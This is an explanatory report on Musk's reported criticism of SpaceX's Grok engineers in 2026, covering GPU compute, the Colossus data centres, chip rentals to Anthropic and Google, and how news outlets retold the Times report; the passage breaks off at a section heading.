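# Musk's reported criticism of SpaceX's Grok engineers and their use of GPUs, published in November 2026

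## SpaceX's AI unit and how it came to rent chips to rivals

On 23 November 2026 The New York Times published an article (the Times report) about Elon Musk, chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, and the engineers who build its artificial intelligence. Musk told staff that SpaceX was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in developing AI, and warned that anyone who wasted the company's chips could lose their job, according to *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a summary of the Times report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

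SpaceX makes a family of AI models called Grok and a chatbot of the same name. It also rents a large part of its computing capacity to other AI developers, and Anthropic is one of its biggest computing customers. Both businesses are new to SpaceX, which acquired its AI unit in February 2026 and agreed to its first big rental in May.

### GPUs and compute

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a specialised chip first designed to draw images on a screen. Drawing images takes many simple calculations at once, and AI models need the same kind of arithmetic. "Compute" is the industry's word for computing capacity. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, defines compute to include the chips and the networking, storage and power systems around them. Companies measure compute either in GPUs or in the electrical power a site can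 draw. SpaceX's first large data centre, Colossus 1, has over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, roughly what a small electric heater uses.

An AI company first needs GPUs to train a model, which starts as an enormous set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The GPUs process text and other data and change those numbers a little at a time until the model captures the patterns in the data. This can take months, and the company earns nothing from the model while it is being trained.

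Once the model is finished, the company needs GPUs to respond to users' requests, a process called inference. The need grows with the number of users and the amount of computation spent on each answer. SpaceX told investors that the "reasoning" models that appeared in 2024 give better results when they have more computation. A company with too few GPUs has to train more slowly or ration its users, while any GPUs it has paid for but doesn't need sit idle unless it can find someone else to use them.

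### From xAI to SpaceXSI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to catch up with OpenAI and other developers, and the company released its first Grok model that November. In March 2025 xAI bought the owner of X, Musk's social network. SpaceX then bought xAI, effective 2 February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Musk said combining the companies would make it easier to put data centres in space, where he expects solar power to get around the cost of electricity on Earth.

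The unit has changed its name twice since. Musk announced in May that he was dissolving xAI into SpaceX as SpaceXAI, and the formal rebranding followed in July. On 4 October, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), Musk said the unit would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump had pushed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". All three names refer to the same organisation.

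Most of xAI's founders have left. In March 2026 Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw image generation, announced his departure. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports that Musk wrote the same day that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt. About two weeks later, the last two of Musk's eleven co-founders had reportedly left too, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). One of them, Manuel Kroiss, had led the team for pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training a model.

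The losses went beyond the founders. The Information, a technology news site, counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had worked on Grok and left after the February acquisition, some of them for Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines. That count includes layoffs and firings as well as resignations, so it doesn't show how many people chose to leave. The unit still had many people, as the engineers' group chat in the Times report had hundreds of members. But SpaceX lost almost all of the founding group, including the person who ran the part of the work that used the most computing power.

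SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026, and its shares closed up 19% that day, Asianet Newsable reported. The listing put the AI unit's finances in front of outside investors. SpaceX reports them as its AI segment, which combined compute, Grok and X at the time of the prospectus and now also includes the coding tool Cursor. In 2025 the segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. SpaceX made $12.7 billion of capital investments in it that year, more than in its rockets and its Starlink satellite internet service combined.

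### Colossus and its idle chips

SpaceX's AI data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, are called Colossus. xAI brought the first cluster of Colossus 1 online in 2024, in 122 days, by converting an existing factory. SpaceX compares this with an industry norm of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. That norm is for building on empty land, so the comparison somewhat favours the company, but 122 days was still very fast. The first cluster of Colossus 2, which has sites in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi, took 91 days. By June 2026 Colossus 1 and 2 together supplied about one gigawatt.

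In 2025 xAI was using less than half of the computing capacity of its first Colossus data centre, according to IT之家's summary of the Times report. Several executives advised Musk to rent out idle capacity and recover some of the cost, but he at first refused. Their advice suggests that many of the chips had no work to do, and that the low figure did not just reflect the normal tendency of busy GPUs to run below their rated speed while they wait for data.

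Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, explained the case for renting to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*. He said that once a company has built the data centre, it has spent that money whether or not the chips are used, and the main remaining costs are electricity and a fairly small staff. Almost all of the rent above those costs is cash that an idle chip would not bring in.

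In April 2026 SpaceX made its first agreement to supply compute to an outside company, Cursor. The two firms also planned to improve Grok together, and SpaceX took an option to buy Cursor. Anthropic asked to rent capacity the same month, and according to IT之家, this request changed Musk's mind.

Anthropic was an unlikely customer, because Musk had called it "evil" and "misanthropic" on X in February. But unlike Grok, Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion, and it had been rationing access to its Claude models, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. On 6 May the two companies announced that Anthropic would take all of the capacity at Colossus 1, and that day Anthropic doubled one of the usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool. Musk said he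 agreed to the deal because he had spent time with Anthropic's staff and been reassured about them, and because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

### Why Colossus 1 suited a tenant better than Grok

Musk did not explain why the training had moved. On 12 June, the day of the stock market listing, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that SpaceX had tried to use Colossus 1 for its own models and run into technical trouble. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, took this to mean that SpaceX rented out the site because it could not make it work for Grok, rather than because it had spare capacity. Two longer retellings appeared in Chinese, 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026) and 卜's *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*. The second adds that SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

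SpaceX had planned to join three data centre campuses into a single cluster and train its most advanced models across all three. One of them, Colossus 1, is more than ten miles from the other two. When SpaceX linked it to them, there were delays in sending data between the sites, which ageing network equipment made worse. Colossus 1 also had a mix of Nvidia's Hopper chips, newer Blackwell chips and some older accelerators, while the other campuses mostly used Blackwell.

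This matters for training because the GPUs work through it in shared steps. In each step, the engineers divide the work among thousands of GPUs, and each GPU calculates how its share of the data would change the model's parameters. The GPUs then exchange their results, combine them and update the model before the next step begins. A step therefore usually takes as long as the slowest chip needs, plus any part of the exchange that the chips have to wait for. If 99 chips finish their share in one second and one older chip takes two, the 99 have to wait, and the group runs at about half the speed it would reach without the old chip.

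Distance between buildings slows the exchange of data between GPUs. A signal crosses ten miles of optical fibre in roughly a tenth of a millisecond, but a training run repeats the exchange a huge number of times and moves a great deal of data in each round. If the links between buildings are old or low-bandwidth, every GPU in the cluster waits for them. Engineers can reduce the delays from slow chips and slow links, for instance by giving slower chips less work. According to Bloomberg's sources, SpaceX decided that renting out the site was worth more than the effort of fixing it.

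A tenant that mainly answers users' questions largely avoids these problems. One machine or a small group can handle a whole question without waiting for machines that are busy with other questions. Older chips answer fewer questions per hour but do not slow down the newer ones. The tenant also does not have to connect the building to another one ten miles away. Anthropic said it would use the capacity at Colossus 1 for this kind of work, serving paying Claude subscribers, and it already ran Claude on three different makes of chip. The Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* had said in May, a month before Bloomberg's report, that the mixed chips were a poor fit for training Grok but good enough for Anthropic to run its models on.

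Bloomberg's account fits Musk's own, since a company that could not train well on Colossus 1 would naturally move its training elsewhere. It also partly fits the low use in 2025. A site can be unsuitable for the biggest job and still have spare capacity, so Constantin's contrast between the two is probably too sharp. The technical faults can explain why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 first, but not why it went on to rent out parts of Colossus 2, a better site. Its agreements with Anthropic also covered chips at Colossus 2, and the start-up Reflection, which develops open-source models, took Nvidia's recent GB300 chips there, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*. These were the newer machines that SpaceX was supposed to be keeping for itself.

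Outside demand explains more of that. Google became a tenant within weeks of Anthropic, under an agreement with payments starting in October. Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit rating agency Moody's, said in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that SpaceX could charge a premium because its customers needed computing power at once and a new data centre can take years to build. SpaceX was also about to sell shares, and the analysts Roytburg interviewed in May thought the Anthropic deal had more to do with the coming prospectus than with any change of opinion about Anthropic.

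In its prospectus, SpaceX described renting as a flexible use of capacity that it could take back for its own projects. It was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, and its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said the company had not given up on its own AI services. Musk said SpaceX might need to reclaim the capacity at Colossus 1 if compute became extremely tight, which the contract allows with enough notice.

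The rental business still grew quickly. The AI segment brought in about 17% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, when it had no customers renting chips on this scale. By November 2026, the AI unit's share was more than half, according to IT之家's account of the Times report.

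## What Musk reportedly told the engineers, and when

As the rental business grew, Musk pressed the engineers who build Grok to account for the GPUs they still had. Much of this happened in a group chat with several hundred of the AI unit's engineers, according to IT之家. Musk posted data there, asked for weekly reports and briefly changed the chat's name in August. The date or setting of his other remarks to staff is less clear, including a warning that people could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs.

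### The chat and the data Musk posted

Musk was already using a large group chat to manage the engineers before the summer. *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup*, published after SpaceX bought xAI in February, describes a "massive group chat that's active at all hours". In the six months before that report, Musk had ordered changes to products, moved engineers to other work and cut staff on important teams. *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk* reports that when Ross Nordeen, the last of Musk's co-founders, left in the spring, he lost access to the company's systems and disappeared from a chat that included Musk and hundreds of engineers.

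This may be the chat described in the Times report, since the size and membership match, but nothing confirms it. The members knew that Musk could reassign them or close their team, so they had reason to take even an offhand post seriously.

At some point Musk posted data in the chat to show that SpaceX was behind its competitors in AI development. IT之家 doesn't say when he posted it or what it measured. He may have posted scores on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI models, which would mean that Grok did worse on those tests. Figures on users or sales would mean that fewer people chose Grok or paid for it, a problem engineers would address differently.

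### The weekly GPU reviews

Musk told some engineers to report on their work in the chat every week, to show that they needed the expensive GPUs they were using. IT之家, citing people familiar with the matter, also describes weekly meetings at which he asked engineers to explain their GPU use. The reports and the meetings may have been parts of one routine. Over the same period, Musk became more interested in how to charge for Grok and the company's other AI products.

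According to IT之家, Musk began to examine the AI unit's use of compute more strictly as SpaceX went public, which would put the start of the meetings around the June listing. It is unclear when the written reports began, or whether they or the meetings were still going on in November.

The timing makes sense because the chips had become more valuable. In 2025, when much of xAI's first data centre stood idle, a failed experiment cost xAI little beyond electricity and the engineers' time. By the summer of 2026, other companies were paying for the same kind of capacity. *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* (Popa, 2026) reports that Google's contract is for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs at $920 million a month, which is about $8,400 per GPU each month. At that price, an experiment that occupies 1,000 GPUs for a week uses capacity that SpaceX could rent out for about $1.9 million, if it could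 find a tenant.

### The renaming in August

In August, Musk briefly changed the name of the engineers' chat to "Sell compute because we can't compete". IT之家 attributes this to internal messages that the Times saw. The messages are better evidence than a chat member's memory because they give both the wording and the month. It is not known how long the name stayed up, what the chat was called before, or what Musk and the engineers wrote around that time.

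SpaceX was already selling a great deal of compute by then. Anthropic alone paid it an estimated $5 billion from July to September, more than a third of SpaceX's total revenue, according to *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). Every engineer in the chat could therefore have known what the first half of the name described. The reason Musk gave for renting out compute is more notable, because SpaceX had told investors that renting was a flexible use of capacity it could later take back.

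It is unclear what he meant because "sell" has no subject. The name could be an order ("sell compute") or a shortened description ("we sell compute"). As an order, it would state a policy of renting out chips because SpaceX's own models cannot compete. But the engineers who build Grok do not negotiate rental contracts, so the most they could do to carry out that policy would be to give up some of their GPUs. As a description, it is just an unflattering account of what the company was doing, and the "we" includes Musk.

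Musk may also have meant the name as a taunt. The people in the chat were there to build models that could compete, and he may have wanted to annoy them into proving him wrong. If so, he was describing a situation he wanted the engineers to change rather than a plan.

"Compute" and "compete" differ by one letter, and Musk may have chosen the phrase partly because it sounded funny. The name's short life is consistent with either a joke or a rebuke that everyone had seen by the end of the day, and a joke could still express what he believed. The word "can't" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that SpaceX could not compete that summer or that it never would.

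The circumstances don't settle what Musk meant by the chat name. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that around 15 August he told the staff of Cursor, the coding company SpaceX had just bought, that he "wasn't used to losing". In that mood, he might have written the name in resignation or to provoke people. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) connects the name with the view that renting out hardware pays better than developing better products, which is closer to the policy reading.

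### "Revenue per GPU, not benchmarks"

Musk told staff that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks", according to *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026). He reportedly added that a company unable to pay for its GPUs would either go bankrupt or become a "computer rental company", and ended by telling staff to "move the needle on revenue".

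Revenue per GPU is the income earned over a period divided by the number of GPUs used to earn it. If 1,000 GPUs running Grok brought in $5 million in a month, the figure would be $5,000 per GPU. An engineer could raise it by getting more customers to pay, or by serving the same customers with fewer GPUs. A better benchmark score doesn't raise it directly, though it may attract customers later.

Musk's warning about becoming a rental company is somewhat odd because SpaceX was already earning billions of dollars from rentals. He puts that outcome next to bankruptcy, as something that happens to a company whose own products don't earn enough. That makes the warning hard to read as praise for renting, although he also concedes that renting can keep a company alive.

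Ehsan doesn't date the quotation or say whether Musk wrote it in the engineers' chat. In the next paragraph he dates the renaming of the chat to August, and the two may well come from the same month, since both contrast selling compute with competing with Grok. Faisal paraphrases the remark and attributes it to three people familiar with the matter. The quotation is more than 40 words long, which is hard to remember exactly, so it may come from a written message.

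### The warning about wasted GPUs

Musk also warned staff that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind its competitors could be fired, and he called such waste a betrayal of the team. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, calls wasting GPUs a "firing offense". Faisal includes the remark about betrayal but not the threat of firing.

The warning probably came in August, but only the renaming is clearly dated to that month. IT之家 reports the warning in the sentence after the renaming and doesn't date it separately. Faisal puts both in a single sentence that begins "In August", which most readers would take to cover the warning as well. But both were condensing the Times report, and Faisal could easily have extended the renaming's date to the warning by combining the two in one sentence.

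It is also unclear what Musk counted as waste. The clearest case is an engineer who reserves a block of GPUs and leaves them idle. That would explain the talk of betrayal, because colleagues might have to wait for the same chips. Waste could also include a badly prepared training run that has to start again. A stricter owner might include any experiment that didn't lead to a better product, but engineers can't know beforehand which experiments will work. A warning that broad would give them a reason to avoid risky ideas, including some that might help Grok catch up. Musk's condition, that the company was failing to compete, explains the harsh tone but doesn't define what an engineer may do.

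### Did Musk say that renting pays better?

IT之家 and Ehsan both begin by reporting that Musk told staff SpaceX was falling behind in AI, and so could earn more by renting out its compute than by using it for its own products. Neither quotes him directly. IT之家's article, dated 24 November, says he told them this "recently", which could mean that month or earlier.

He may have said this on a separate occasion, or the claim may sum up the remarks already described, since the chat name and the message about revenue per GPU together come close to it. Kitson writes more cautiously that Musk expressed concern that the company's AI development was lagging, and that this "suggests" renting is more lucrative. In that version, the comparison could be an inference from what Musk said.

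IT之家 describes a choice between using *all* of the data centres' capacity for SpaceX's own AI products and renting capacity to competitors. SpaceX could reject the first option and still keep a large share of the chips for Grok. It did continue to develop Grok, and in the autumn Musk's companies moved engineers to Grok's core model and coding abilities from Digital Optimus, a project to build an AI office worker.

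### Which remarks date from August

The table gives the date, audience and reported evidence for each remark or act. "Not stated" means the accounts describe the event but not how the Times learned of it.

| Remark or act | Date | Audience | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly meetings on GPU use | From about June | Engineers | People familiar with the matter, per IT之家 |
| Weekly reports in the chat | Undated | Some of the engineers | Not stated |
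| Chat renamed "Sell compute because we can't compete" | August | Several hundred engineers | Messages the Times saw, per IT之家 |
| Warning about wasting GPUs | Probably August | Staff | Not stated |
| "Revenue per GPU, not benchmarks" | Undated, possibly August | Staff | Three people familiar with the matter, per Faisal |
| Data showing SpaceX behind | Undated | Several hundred engineers | Not stated |
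| Renting pays better than using the chips for SpaceX's own products | "Recently", as of 24 November | Staff | Not stated |
| Mike Nicolls tells staff that SpaceX is behind Anthropic | November | Staff meeting | Not stated |

Two events clearly happened in November. The Times published its article on the 23rd, and earlier that month Mike Nicolls, the head of the AI unit, said several times at a staff meeting that SpaceX was behind Anthropic. His comments are recent evidence of what the unit's leaders thought, but they are not Musk's.

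SpaceX had less rental income in August, when Musk chose the chat name, than in November, when the public read about it. Google's payments started in October. Anthropic and SpaceX signed and amended their agreements between May and October, and Anthropic does not expect to have all of its capacity until December. The name is therefore weak evidence of what Musk thought of Grok's chances by November.

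### The response from SpaceX and Musk

SpaceX did not comment on the Times report, according to Ehsan. The company has neither confirmed nor disputed the quotations, but this is weak evidence about their accuracy because companies often refuse to discuss internal messages. Musk was not known to have replied directly by early December.

He did talk about the rental business in public. At the Times' DealBook summit, the week before the article appeared, Musk said that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts of capacity, which Faisal puts at about four and a half times what SpaceX had running at the end of October. On 29 November, Popa reported that Musk said Google wanted to rent more as well. Neither remark explains why he told his engineers that they couldn't compete.

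## How news outlets sourced and retold the remarks

Most people who read about Musk's remarks read a retelling of the Times report, and everything here about that report also comes from other outlets' retellings. At least seven appeared between the night of 23 November and the early hours of 26 November. They agree on most points, but only because they repeat the same report. They also differ in ways that change what Musk seems to have said, or when.

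### One original, many copies

IT之家, Ehsan, Faisal and Kitson all credit the Times, and none claims to have spoken to anyone at SpaceX or seen a message from the engineers' chat. If the Times misdated a message or misunderstood a source, all four would have repeated the mistake, so their agreement doesn't make the Times's account more likely to be correct. Ehsan's line that SpaceX did not comment may also be copied, because Ehsan doesn't say whether the company declined to answer the Times or Ehsan's own outlet, the financial site 24/7 Wall St.

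Ehsan, Faisal and Kitson probably repeated the Times's figure for Google's rent without checking it themselves. All three put the rent at about $800 million a month and credit the Times. IT之家 gives $920 million, citing SpaceX's filings, and Popa uses the same figure. Over the 33 months of the contract, from October 2026 to June 2029, the difference comes to about $4 billion. The Times may have had a reason for the lower figure, but none of the three writers gives one.

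A few points have separate support. In August, three months before the Times report, The Information described a meeting where Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" while Tesla and SpaceX dominated their industries. That article drew on five anonymous insiders, according to Pearl's summary of it in Gizmodo. Two newsrooms have now reported that Musk told staff his AI company was behind. Neither named its sources, so some of the same people may have talked to both, but the two reports describe different occasions, a speech to newly acquired staff and a post in the engineers' chat.

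The Information reported SpaceX's cuts to its image and video team before the Times did, in *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, which cites people familiar with the situation. The Times is the only known original source for the chat name, the warning about wasted GPUs and the remark about revenue per GPU.

### What the Times's sources could know

The Times relied on people familiar with the matter and on internal messages. Faisal and IT之家 both mention three people but differ on what those people confirmed. Faisal cites them for the remark that income per chip matters more than benchmark scores. IT之家 cites them for the much less sensitive claim that SpaceX has rented out capacity since May and earns billions of dollars a month from it. Both could be right, since the three people may have confirmed several things. But the rentals also appear in company filings, so they hardly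 need an anonymous source, unlike the remark about revenue per GPU.

Three people who each heard or read a remark themselves are much better evidence than one, but if two of them heard about it from the third, those two add very little. The phrase "familiar with the matter" could describe either case. Three people's word is a reasonable basis for believing that Musk told staff to care about income per chip. An argument that depends on his having called it the "only" thing that mattered is riskier, unless the Times also had that remark in writing.

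A reporter who has the messages still has to choose which ones to quote, and the Times presumably picked the most striking. The post just before the renaming, or the replies after it, might change how readers interpret the name.

IT之家 also cites an internal memo in which Mike Nicolls explained the closure of the image and video team as a way to match staff and resources to business priorities. The memo is good evidence of what management told its staff, but weaker evidence of the real reason for the closure.

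### Four accounts from the same day

The four accounts that credit the Times all carry the date 24 November. The table compares how they handle some of the same facts.

| Account | Headline | Date of the renaming | Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month | Google's monthly rent | Right to end Anthropic's contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT之家 | Musk "admits" (承认) that SpaceX is behind | August | Due once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December | $920 million | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
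| Ehsan | Musk "reportedly told staff" | August | Already being paid | About $800 million | 90 days' notice |
| Faisal | Musk "admits" that SpaceX is behind | August | Due once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in December | About $800 million | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Kitson | Musk "turns to selling" compute | None given | Already being paid | About $800 million | Not mentioned |

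The two accounts with the boldest headlines describe the contracts most carefully. Faisal, writing for Paktechstan, a small Pakistani technology site, kept two conditions that Ehsan left out, though Ehsan attributed the remarks more carefully. Kitson's article, on the Irish site TechCentral.ie, credits its text to another outlet, Business AM, so it is probably at least two steps removed from the Times. Of the four accounts, it also differs most from the others.

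### From "told staff" to "admits"

Ehsan uses "reportedly" in the headline and first sentence but omits it from the "Quick Read" summary at the top of the page, presenting as fact that Musk told staff SpaceX was falling behind. Kitson names the Times when introducing the rental figures, then describes Musk's concerns and the chat name without attribution. These omissions don't change the remarks, but readers of these passages would not learn that the remarks come from unnamed people and from messages that only the Times is known to have seen.

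"Admits" is a bigger change. It appears only in IT之家's headline, while the article opens with Musk telling (表示) employees that the company is behind. The verb suggests that he had resisted this conclusion, but he may simply have been complaining about his engineers' work.

IT之家 prints the chat's ambiguous English name and adds a Chinese version that means roughly "because unable to compete, therefore sell compute". The Chinese version puts the cause first, which makes the name read more like an explanation than an order.

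IBTimes UK moved from cautious wording to a much stronger claim in about twelve hours. *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) appeared early on 25 November, with a photo caption in which Musk "reportedly questioned" SpaceX's competitiveness. That afternoon, the site published *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026), by a different writer, with a summary in which Musk "reportedly admitted SpaceX cannot compete with AI rivals".

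This rewording changes the meaning more than any of the others. A company can be behind its rivals and still compete with them, and it may still catch up. Musk's only known use of "can't" about competing is in the chat name, which he may have meant as a joke or a taunt. Adding "reportedly" does not fix this, because the fuller accounts of the Times report describe a complaint about falling behind and a chat name, which the summary combines into an admission.

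The second headline also puts "Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them" in quotation marks, although none of the fuller accounts attributes the phrase to Musk or anyone else. A reader who saw only the headline could easily take it for Musk's own words.

### A chat name without its date

Kitson paraphrases the new name instead of quoting it, and nothing in the article indicates that the renaming happened about three months earlier. Without a date, the name looks like a comment on SpaceX's position in November.

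IBTimes UK's first article gives a similar impression. Its subheading places the message at a time when SpaceX was expanding its data centre business "while scaling back projects within its AI division". The two closures in the fuller accounts came after the message. SpaceX ended its AI companions project in September and broke up the Grok Imagine team, which made its image and video generator, in November. Musk may already have been planning cuts in August, but a reader of the subheading would probably assume they were under way when he renamed the chat.

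Kitson also misdates the end of the Grok Imagine team, placing it in September along with the closure of the other project. IT之家 and Faisal both date it to November, which fits The Information's report of about 60 layoffs in the preceding week. SpaceX made the two decisions about two months apart, the second shortly before the Times published its article, but Kitson's version presents them as one round of cuts soon after the summer.

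### The $3.1 billion and the exit clause

Ehsan and Kitson both write as if Anthropic was already paying SpaceX $3.1 billion a month. According to IT之家, Anthropic expects to pay that amount once it has all the capacity it ordered, and 卜 writes that payments at that level start in December. Faisal's estimate for the third quarter works out to about $1.7 billion a month. SpaceX was still delivering capacity in the autumn, so the November payment was probably between the two figures.

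At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would have paid $9.3 billion over a quarter. SpaceX's AI revenue from all customers in the third quarter was only $7.6 billion, according to the filings Ehsan cites. The payments therefore can't have been at that level for long, though they could have reached it after the quarter ended, almost two months before Ehsan's article.

Faisal credits the Times with reporting that Anthropic *will* pay the money after delivery, while Ehsan credits it with reporting that Anthropic pays now. The Times may have used both phrasings in different places, or one of the two writers may have changed the tense. The present-tense version overstates how much SpaceX was earning from rentals when the remarks became public, and overstates even more how much it was earning in August, when Musk renamed the chat.

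The contracts also have an initial noncancelable period, during which neither side may end them. Ehsan mentions the right to leave on 90 days' notice but not this restriction, so a reader could think Anthropic was free to give notice in November. The "Quick Read" also seems to apply the 90-day clause to Google, while IT之家 describes it only for Anthropic's agreements.

Kitson leaves out the exit clause and writes, citing unnamed analysts, that SpaceX's business model favours "the stability of rental income". Ehsan's omission makes the rent look less secure over the next few months than it was, while Kitson's makes it look more secure after that than it will be.

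### The "AI tutoring programme"

Kitson calls the project that SpaceX ended in September an "AI tutoring programme". Ehsan and Faisal call it AI companions. IT之家 calls it an "AI girlfriend" project and describes animated characters that users could talk to aloud, including one named Ani that would undress on request. No other account mentions a tutoring product.

The mistake of calling the AI companion a tutoring service may have come from a translation, or from someone guessing what the companion was for. It doesn't change Musk's remarks, but it affects what SpaceX appears to have given up. Closing a tutoring service would suggest that the company was abandoning a useful product to save chips, while closing an animated girlfriend is easier to see as dropping a distraction, whatever Musk's actual reason.

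### TechRadar's "because"

Udinmwen (2026) covered the story for TechRadar in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, an article to which TechRadar gave several titles. The social media title states only that SpaceX earns billions from renting compute to Anthropic and Google. The web page title goes further, saying that wasting GPUs is a firing offence "because Anthropic and Google are paying billions to rent that exact capacity".

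IT之家 and Faisal connect the warning with SpaceX's failure to compete, not with the rentals. An engineer given that version could still justify a large experiment by showing that it might help Grok catch up. The page title implies a much stricter test, that the experiment must be worth more than another company would pay to rent the same chips.

The word "exact" can't be literally accurate, because chips that SpaceX has already rented to Anthropic or Google are not available for its own engineers to waste. The rentals may still have been part of the reason for the warning, but the title presents this inference about Musk's motives as fact.

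TechRadar's summary for social media attributes more than half of SpaceX's income to renting out compute. But IT之家 and Ehsan attribute that share to the whole AI unit, which also earns income from its own products.

### What some outlets added

Several writers included information that readers could use to check the remarks. IT之家 took the terms of Anthropic's agreements, including a maximum total of $120.5 billion, from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in November. It also cited Nicolas Owens, a Morningstar analyst, on renting. But it didn't mention that its figure for Google's rent differs from the one other outlets credit to the Times.

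Ehsan and Faisal added third-quarter results, which let readers compare the Times's claim about the AI unit's share of revenue with the company's numbers. Ehsan also noted that two customers provide most of the rental income, and that their payments help fund models that could put Grok further behind.

SpaceX's shares rose 4.35% on 23 November, just after the investment bank Jefferies started covering the company with a "buy" rating and a target of $210. Faisal concluded from the rise that investors seemed unbothered by the Times report. Ehsan drew the sounder conclusion that the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the report, because the whole market had risen strongly that day and the Jefferies rating could also have lifted the shares.

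## The reading that Musk admitted Grok cannot compete

The simplest interpretation of the chat name is that Musk had decided Grok could not match the models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and was telling the engineers so. IBTimes UK takes this view furthest, filing its second article under the topic "Elon Musk's 'We Can't Compete' admission". Faisal also calls it an "admission", and "a remarkable reversal" for a company that wanted to beat the firms it now supplies. In Kitson's headline, Musk turns to selling compute as his AI efforts "stagnate".

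None of these short news articles argues the case for this reading at length. The case is stronger than it appears in them, because Musk said similar things to other audiences and SpaceX began using a competitor's model in one of its own products. But it also needs evidence that Grok was far enough behind for "can't compete" to be a fair description.

### What Musk and Nicolls said elsewhere

Musk made the same complaint more fully in his August speech to Cursor's staff, where he is less likely to have been joking. He spoke by video on the day SpaceX announced that it had completed its purchase of Cursor, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Pearl adds that Musk said Grok was not the market leader and desperately needed to catch up, and that he apparently praised Anthropic.

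The speech supports this reading well because Musk gave it in the same month that the chat name dates from, to people who had only just joined the company. However, even the line about not being used to losing is The Information's summary, not a direct quotation. Musk also told the staff that AI would become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. He would have had little reason to set that goal if he had concluded that Grok could never compete.

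*Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Musk said publicly on 10 November that the upcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This remark doesn't depend on anonymous sources, but it concerned an unfinished model. *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Grok 4.8 had just entered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. Musk said its scores were still rising but he was not impressed by its current state. He blamed part of the delay on a rewrite of the software that trains and runs the model.

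Musk was therefore comparing a partly trained model with a finished one. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. The comparison is still unflattering, because Anthropic had released a stronger model than Opus 5.5 the day before.

Mike Nicolls repeatedly told staff that month that SpaceX was behind Anthropic, which suggests that the AI unit's management shared this view and that it wasn't just Musk's mood. Nicolls was responsible for the unit's work and had no obvious reason to understate it, except perhaps to make the staff work harder.

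### Rival models inside SpaceX

Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (April 2026) reports that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective. Some xAI staff wrote code with Claude, although xAI had spent months trying to persuade businesses to use Grok for coding.

Pearl goes further, implying that nobody at xAI who liked to code with AI used Grok. Bloomberg wrote only of "some" engineers and "certain staffers". Its report also describes the spring, before SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 in August. It is therefore weak evidence of how staff regarded Grok when Musk renamed the chat.

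The change to Grok Bot is harder to explain away. Grok Bot, an app that carries out tasks for its users, used only SpaceX's own models when it launched in August. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post of 7 October in which Musk wrote that SpaceX would now use "the best back end model for any given task". Midjourney and Suno might only fill gaps in what Grok offers, since they make images and music, but Claude Opus 5.5 does the same kind of work as Grok.

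SpaceX had released Grok 4.7 only 16 days earlier and had trained it to work with Grok Bot, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). Musk was conceding that the company's newest model was not always the best choice, even in Grok Bot. He didn't say which tasks would go to Claude, so it is unclear how much he was conceding. Users had reported trouble reaching Grok the day before, so SpaceX may also have wanted a backup. An app that picks the best model for each job can still compete for customers, even if Grok does less of the work.

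### How far Grok trailed

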